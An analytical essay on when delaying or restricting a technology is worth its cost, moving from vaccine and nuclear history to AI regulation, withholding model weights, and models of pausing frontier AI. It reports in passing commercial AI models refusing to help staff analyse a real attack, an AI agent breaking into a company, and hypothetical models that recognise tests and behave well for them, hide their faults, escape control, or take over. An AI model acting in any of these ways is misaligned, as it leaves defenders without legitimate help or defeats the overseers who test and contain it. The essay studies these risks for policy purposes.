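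The pandemic never came, but doctors found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total. Kilbourne mentions a clinical trial of 3,000 people, which would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including at least one extra case. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, which effectively ended it. Its budget was $137 million, about $3 for each person vaccinated.

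The damage to the government's credibility is harder to measure. Sencer and Millar recall that many people thought politics had driven the programme, partly because President Gerald Ford had announced it himself and let photographers take pictures of him getting the injection. The next health secretary dismissed Sencer. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the episode caused a lasting backlash against flu vaccination.

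Sencer had an interest in defending the decision, but he and Millar are right that the outcome alone does not prove it wrong. If a danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, 19 out of 20 restrictions against such dangers will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if every one of them was justified. The public sees the 19 false alarms and may be less willing to comply next time. If one false alarm made the next restriction fail one time in five, it would add almost 10 to the expected cost of facing another danger like the fast case. A decision-maker who expects more such dangers should include that in the cost of restricting now.

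### Lost benefits and rules aimed at the wrong danger

A restriction also delays any benefits the technology would have brought. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that heavy regulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, which cheaper reactors would have prevented. That estimate depends on how much of nuclear power's high cost comes from regulation. Lifting the rules now would not undo any deaths they caused.

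Regulation can also change which version of a technology survives. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, recount that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of nuclear reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Developers are only now returning to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors. A temporary restriction can therefore have permanent effects if it falls more heavily on some designs than others.

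Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar risk in limiting the size of AI models. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with their users' intentions. If so, a size limit could hold back the technology that would solve the problem.

Early rules may also address the wrong danger. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". The process was slow enough for legislators to correct this mistake by adding a chapter on general-purpose models before they passed the act. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base whose final training run apparently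 cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the research before the final run, but the example still suggests that a statutory threshold can quickly become obsolete.

### How easily AI rules change

Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is "stickier" than people expect, meaning that governments struggle to change course once they commit to an approach. But so far, lawmakers have changed two of the best-known AI laws before their main duties took effect.

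The EU was due to apply most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, an amendment has delayed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has only gained time, leaving in place what she sees as excessive demands.

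Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law covers automated systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Companies must give anyone who receives an unfavourable decision a plain explanation within 30 days, and that person can ask for a human review (葉, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, 2026). Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to correct most violations.

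PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than the old one and confirmed on 20 November that it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) object that the attorney general has offered only enforcement discretion, which gives companies nothing firm to plan around.

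These cases show that legislatures can revise AI rules within two years, but they are weak evidence that a government would lift a restriction already in force. The EU also postponed its rules for reasons other than learning that high-risk systems were safe. The expected cost of h + 2 assumes that when a restriction ends depends on evidence. If it depends on missing paperwork or lobbying instead, the restriction may end too early as well as too late.

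Postponement may also make companies slower to prepare for the next deadline. Those that prepared for the original dates can't recover the extra cost of preparing early, while those that waited have saved money. Slower preparation would make it harder for a government to impose an urgent restriction quickly.

### Three views on when to regulate

In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) applies real-options theory to AI bills. He argues that a regulator who waits can still act later with better information, so the value of that flexibility should count against passing a bill now. He adds that the US government already has more than 500 AI-related regulations, standards and other documents, along with powers to protect consumers and recall products. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention.

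This is Pindyck's argument about the sunk cost of intervention, and it is sound for harms that a recall or a lawsuit can largely repair. But Rinehart does not weigh the sunk benefit of acting early. Detecting an existential danger is useful only if someone can respond before the point of no return, and in the fast case even an instant response would usually come too late.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, agree that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but want them to prepare for it urgently, an approach they call "radical optionality". Governments would protect whistleblowers, test models, hire technical experts, help secure model weights against theft, and require AI companies to report safety information. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on these preparations because they think there is a real chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial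 Revolution within ten years. They expect the burden on companies to be small. For example, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

Winter and Bullock also oppose closing off the option to regulate. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. They argue that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace it with federal rules.

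In the example, measures like these raise q by bringing evidence sooner and shortening the response, which makes waiting safer in the slow case. In the fast case, modest improvements change nothing, because the government should already have acted. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point stop being enough, but say little about how a government would recognise when that happens. They suggest rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, which would help if the trigger came early enough. Bullock (2026) also concedes that a government with the tools to intervene may become too ready to use them, so preparation could make premature restrictions more likely.

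A Harvard Kennedy School paper by Gibson and Tang discusses how to assess AI rules when ordinary cost-benefit analysis is impractical. One method is break-even analysis, which calculates how likely or how large a harm would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. In the example, a temporary restriction costing 10 is better than waiting if the danger is at least 2.2 percent likely in the slow case, or about 1 percent in the fast case. It is also better than permanent intervention unless the danger is more than 75 percent likely. People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it falls within a range this wide.

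Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be close to existential. They also recommend treating regulation as an investment that the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. These recommendations can conflict, since a cautious rule may be expensive to abandon. They are most compatible when lifting a rule immediately ends most of its cost.

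### Withholding a model's weights

A temporary restriction suits the decision whether to publish a model's weights better than almost any other AI decision, because publishing is the only irreversible option. The loss h is whatever the company and potential users forgo while the weights are withheld. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the largest version 264 days after announcing it.

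Commey (2026) objects in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar capability another way. A state agency might steal the weights, train its own model on the withheld model's answers, or use a rival foreign model. The volunteers who maintain widely used software often have none of these options, so withholding may delay defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

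In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 17 months. After a year of withholding, 39 percent of these attackers would still lack the capability, compared with 50 percent of defenders. Immediate publication therefore adds more to defenders' capability than to attackers', if both groups find the model equally useful. If attackers instead needed five years on average and defenders eight months, publication would add 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'. Amateurs with no substitute gain almost the full capability from publication, whatever the other groups can do.

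Commey compares four policies. The company can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with few restrictions. A head start is useful only if the defenders finish their protections before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

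With the baseline values, the best policy is a head start of about 21 months, which is slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. Keeping the model on the company's servers comes third. Commey chose the values for illustration, and the ranking depends heavily on them. When he tried 2,048 combinations, permanent control was best in 8 percent with narrow input ranges and in 32 percent with wide ones.

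Commey represents the inability to recall published weights as a fixed loss of 0.38. On the same scale, publishing with safeguards beats permanent control by 0.35, so a loss of about 0.73 would erase that lead. Nobody has measured the real loss. The company in his analysis also commits to a policy and a publication date in advance. It cannot cancel the release if it learns during a head start that the AI model is more dangerous than it thought, so quasi-option value is zero by construction. A company that expects useful test results therefore has a stronger reason to withhold the weights than his analysis allows.

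A single incident offers some evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. According to Commey, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, and the staff finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers. An approved emergency service might have solved the problem without anyone publishing weights.

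A company may also keep withholding a model after the reason for doing so has gone, because it earns money from being the only source. Commey notes that this income continues whether or not withholding makes anyone safer. But companies have an incentive to publish too, because publishing can win them users and make their model an industry standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

Companies also control what outsiders learn before a release. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models a firm that can make a cheap, easily reversed "patch" or a more expensive "pivot", such as a new base model, that is harder to reverse. The firm also chooses how often to publish information about performance and safety. If controlling information is cheap enough, the firm does best to announce a short period of silence before a major release. Buhai studies product releases in general, not the publication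 of weights, and proposes tests of the prediction but does not run them. If he is right, regulators who rely on voluntary disclosure will learn least just before the steps that are hardest to undo.

### When a rival can take the same step

The value of holding back comes from the options it preserves. In Hells Canyon, several groups wanted to build a dam. If one had held back while another built, the canyon would have been lost anyway, and the group that held back would also have lost the electricity. Only the licensing agency could preserve the choice, because it could refuse them all.

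The same is true of a company that withholds its weights while a rival publishes a comparable model. In Commey's example, a hostile state already has a substitute, so withholding the weights does not reduce that state's capability. Withholding is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders and ordinary users lose. Rivals can catch up quickly. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests.

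In the earlier example, a $10 million delay allowed for tests that catch half of all dangerous models, and a dangerous release would do $2 billion of harm. The delay was worthwhile if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 1 percent. If a rival is 90 percent likely to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, that threshold rises to 10 percent. If the rival is certain to publish, the delay isn't worthwhile however likely the model is to be dangerous.

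This assumes that a second release adds no harm, but the second model might reach more users or have abilities that the first lacked. Commey points out that a model can adequately substitute for another in finding software flaws without being able to carry out an intrusion. A company that says its restraint would be pointless should therefore be able to show that the rival's model can do the same dangerous things.

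Waiting may still be worthwhile if the rivals wait together. Suppose two companies have similar models, and there is a 4 percent chance that both are dangerous and a 96 percent chance that both are safe. Each company can spend $10 million to delay while it runs the tests. If both wait, they prevent $40 million of expected harm at a joint cost of $20 million. If only one waits, it spends $10 million and prevents no harm. A company that cares about all the harm should therefore wait only if it thinks the other is at least 25 percent likely to wait too.

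A company that counts only a fifth of the harm would gain at most $8 million from waiting, less than the $10 million it would cost, so it would publish regardless of what its rival did. A promise to wait by one company would then achieve nothing, but a rule that bound both would be worthwhile. The rule also has to cover everyone who could publish. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Each additional company that has to wait adds another $10 million, so a joint delay by five companies would cost $50 million, more than the $40 million of harm it would prevent.

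## How long a delay in frontier AI would be worth

In most of the cases so far, delay was worthwhile because it gave people time to get more evidence. A delay in developing frontier AI, the most capable models, could be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything new about the danger, because researchers could use the time to make the models safer.

Delaying frontier AI to allow time for safety work has simple option value (SOV), as when a patient postpones an operation until the surgeon has had more practice. Postponing the operation until test results arrive would instead have quasi-option value (QOV). In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster make people more confident that AI is safe without making it safer. Safety research is useful even to someone who is already sure of the danger, so the right length of delay depends on how quickly the research works and how much benefit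 is lost by waiting.

### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the best time to launch AI that far surpasses people, counting only the interests of those now alive. He first compares launching at once with never launching.

Without such AI, he gives the average person 40 more years. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

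(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97 percent. The threshold is that high almost entirely because successful AI is assumed to raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure also comes from comparing launching now only with never launching, which was the flaw in the original case for the dam. A risk can be worth taking if the only alternative is never launching, yet be far too high to take today if a few years of work would reduce it.

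### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom therefore lets the launch happen at any time. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate of r a year. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. His formula for the best delay amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

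which takes

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*)

years, or no time at all if p₀ is already below p*.

If the launch is delayed by a year, the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying of ordinary causes before it happens. She should accept the delay as long as a year of safety work lowers her risk of dying from the launch by more than her chance of missing a launch she would have survived. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the two are equal when the risk is 19 percent, at about 2 percentage points each. The table gives the formula's results for other rates.

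| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% | Best delay if risk starts at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
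| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is intermediate to slow. Fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary, and when progress is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing while people keep dying. With an initial risk of 80 percent, the longest optimal delay is about 20 years, which occurs if the risk falls by 2.5 percent a year. If safety work achieved nothing, launching immediately would be optimal under the formula even at a 95 percent risk.

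Other assumptions change the delays. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens them, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. But if life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten them, because the better life is worth less the later it starts. Aversion to gambling with one's lifespan also lengthens them. If better ordinary medicine halved the death rate before launch, the 9.4-year delay in the table would grow to about 15 years.

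### Pausing at the last stage

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects only moderate progress while researchers have to study systems weaker than one capable of superintelligence. Once they can work on a system that is capable of it, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and slower gains after that.

In most of his scenarios with this pattern, it is best to reach that stage and then pause for a few months or a few years before launching, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some, it is even worth speeding up earlier development to reach the productive stage sooner.

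Another version of the model adds safety tests, which make QOV relevant again. Nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a single test before any safety work would change the estimate to about 20 percent after a pass or 80 percent after a fail. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that the gain from testing is small, partly because he assumes that the tests are infrequent and crude. He also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well for it. If it could, the test results would be much less useful.

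Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development may move to less careful countries, or into military projects if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A pause may also never end, since whoever decides when to launch may always prefer to wait a little longer.

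He worries least about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so such a pause would be very short. Governments could impose longer pauses, with more risk of the problems on his list.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. He acknowledges this and leaves an analysis that includes them to future work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing without taking responsibility for it. Much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised future generations, and he says it showed that very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

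The length of the delay depends heavily on whom one counts. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would ignore ordinary deaths during the delay and count only the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent a year, and the AI risk starts at 50 percent and safety work lowers it by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The same method then gives a delay of about 38 years instead of 9.4, with a launch once the AI risk is below 1 percent.

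Haggstrom also objects that counting years of life leaves out what people want. Many care about their descendants or about humanity's future, and he doubts that most would accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence for that figure, but even if such preferences are common, Bostrom's model excludes them, since it includes people's concern only for others who are already alive.

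His third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, but a patient can refuse surgery, while a launch would impose the risk on everyone. Haggstrom suggests that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would limit who may act on the calculation without changing the expected number of years.

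### The pacing proposals

Bostrom counts deaths from ordinary causes as the harm of waiting. If AI models are dangerous before the final launch, waiting also exposes people to danger from existing models. The economist Li Gan (not the Gans who modelled AI adoption) includes this danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using numbers from a policy proposal.

That proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), comes from the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. It sets out four options:

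- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers, for example, and 25 percent for safety research. They publish the research, which removes most of the incentive to disguise other work as safety.
- They may use AI to help with AI research only if the model is at least nine months old, for example.
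- They must keep the existential risk they cause below a cap, such as 1 percent a month for each company, as judged by outside assessors.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if the assessors are competent, but also the hardest to run well. Fixed shares of computing power would gain most of their extra time while AI was still fairly weak, but the project cares most about slowing down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. It admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

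To illustrate the cap, the group supposes that AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the cap could reduce that to around 40 percent. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. All these figures are its members' judgments, and the risk figures are only examples.

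### What a month's pause is worth

Gan separates two sources of danger in those 18 months. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in operation, so it accumulates with every month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. The chance of catastrophe per month is

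hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard for every later model.

Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months. The total step hazard stays the same but the state hazard grows, so a slower pace increases the danger unless safety research makes up for it. In Gan's example, reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety extends the 18 months to 30. If the safety research achieved nothing, these minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

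Now suppose that development stops for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. If safety knowledge grows by m during the month, it removes about a fraction m of all the hazard still to come, A. In the meantime there is no step hazard, but the current model remains in operation and adds its state hazard, w. The net hazard saved is therefore

value of a month = m × A − w

A total hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the assumed 75 percent probability means that the total hazard, A, starts at 1.386. With m = 0.086 and w = 0.002, the first month of a pause reduces the hazard by 0.117. A 12-month pause reduces it by only about 7.5 times as much, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next to remove. The 12-month pause lowers the total hazard to 0.511, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

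This fall from 75 to 40 percent is built into the model, because Gan chose m so that a year's pause at the start would produce the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. The group gave that figure for the risk cap, which Gan assumes is equivalent to a 12-month pause. The model is more informative about how the value of a pause changes over time. The table applies Gan's formulas to later starting dates.

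| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard removed by a month of safety research | Hazard of standing still for a month | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause is no longer worthwhile after about month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and less of the danger still lies ahead, where new knowledge could reduce it. Moving the capability researchers' computing power to safety extends the limit only to month 16.7.

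This cut-off assumes that the dangerous model stays in operation during the pause. The AI Futures Project argues that a company that catches its model doing something clearly misaligned should withdraw it and wait for good safeguards. If withdrawing the model removed most of its state hazard, pausing in month 17 would also be worthwhile. Withdrawing the model would not help if it had already escaped the company's control.

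The starting risk affects the size of the gain from pausing more than it affects when pausing stops being worthwhile. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to about 4 percent, and pausing would still stop being worthwhile at month 16.

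Such a pause would be worthwhile even if we count only people alive now, as Bostrom does. Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone and success would give people the 1,400-year life expectancy he uses. At a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, going ahead at full speed gives the average person 350 expected years. Pausing for a year to reduce the risk to 40 percent raises this to about 820, after allowing for the chance of dying during the pause. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, a one-year pause would have to cut it by at least 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, and the calculation above gives a cut of about 6.

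### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Gan shows that if safety research isn't productive enough, a government can't guarantee both that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that AI will arrive no more than a year late.

The ceiling in this example is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the hazard almost six times. If they used all the available computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17.2 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is not enough, and the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

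The government needs more than that minimum, because some of the computing power has to go into developing AI. Gan finds one plan that works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. For the first year, companies put all their computing power into safety research. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

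At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. At the full assumed productivity, a plan with 7.5 months of initial research also keeps both promises and leaves the same 8 percent risk, but customers lose only 4.1 percent. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

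In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the speed limit depends on evidence about whether the technology is harmful. The government in Gan's model needs evidence about how well safety research works, but has to make its promises before it has that evidence.

### Early pauses and late ones

In Gan's baseline, where safety research is equally productive at every stage and keeps its value, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning. Bostrom favours pausing near the end, partly because he expects a burst of progress once the final system exists.

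Gan also tests assumptions closer to Bostrom's, in which companies move computing from capability research to safety during the pause. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, starting immediately is still best. If half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best start is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing over starting immediately. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start. Choosing the best date therefore matters far less than pausing at all.

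The two models also differ in how dangerous it is to hold back a powerful system. In Bostrom's basic model, AI does no harm until the launch, so the only losses from a late pause are time and deaths from ordinary causes. In Gan's, a nearly finished system is already the main danger. A pause at that point is much safer if people can keep the system off or securely contained than if they have to leave it running. Bostrom does consider that dangerous uses of nearly finished AI might raise death rates during a pause, and finds this a reason to keep the pause short.

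Growing computing power can also make up for some of the delay. In one of Gan's calculations, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody learns anything about safety, because companies resume with more computing power and pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Bostrom fears this sudden acceleration. It lowers the risk here only because Gan assumes that advancing faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it did, the pause could raise the risk.

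### A year or many years

Several people who agree that AI should slow down disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to Gan, he thinks this could give safety work an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it.

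In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a few months would probably not be enough, because a capable model might hide its faults until it was too late to fix them, and developers might have to stop and repeat training several times. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15 percent even with a well-run slowdown lasting roughly a decade.

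Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what separates these views. The table shows the risk that remains after an initial pause, first with the assumed productivity of safety research and then with half that productivity. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in both cases.

| Length of pause | Risk left at assumed productivity | Risk left at half that productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 40% | 57% |
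| 2 years | 18% | 41% |
| 4 years | 5% | 20% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |

Halving the productivity roughly doubles the time needed to lower the risk to a given level, until the danger of keeping the early model running becomes significant. The figures for long pauses are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that safety research never runs into diminishing returns. If the research slowed down as Bostrom expects, the later years of a pause would remove less risk. The table also counts only the danger during the 18 months of development, not danger from the finished AI.

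If China would catch up in about a year, the United States could manage only the pause in the first row without an agreement. A longer joint pause would give both countries time to accumulate chips, so if the agreement then collapsed, they could race faster than before. Kokotajlo's group therefore proposes that if the deal breaks down, the countries destroy any data centres built after it was made, which would return their computing power to roughly its level before the deal.
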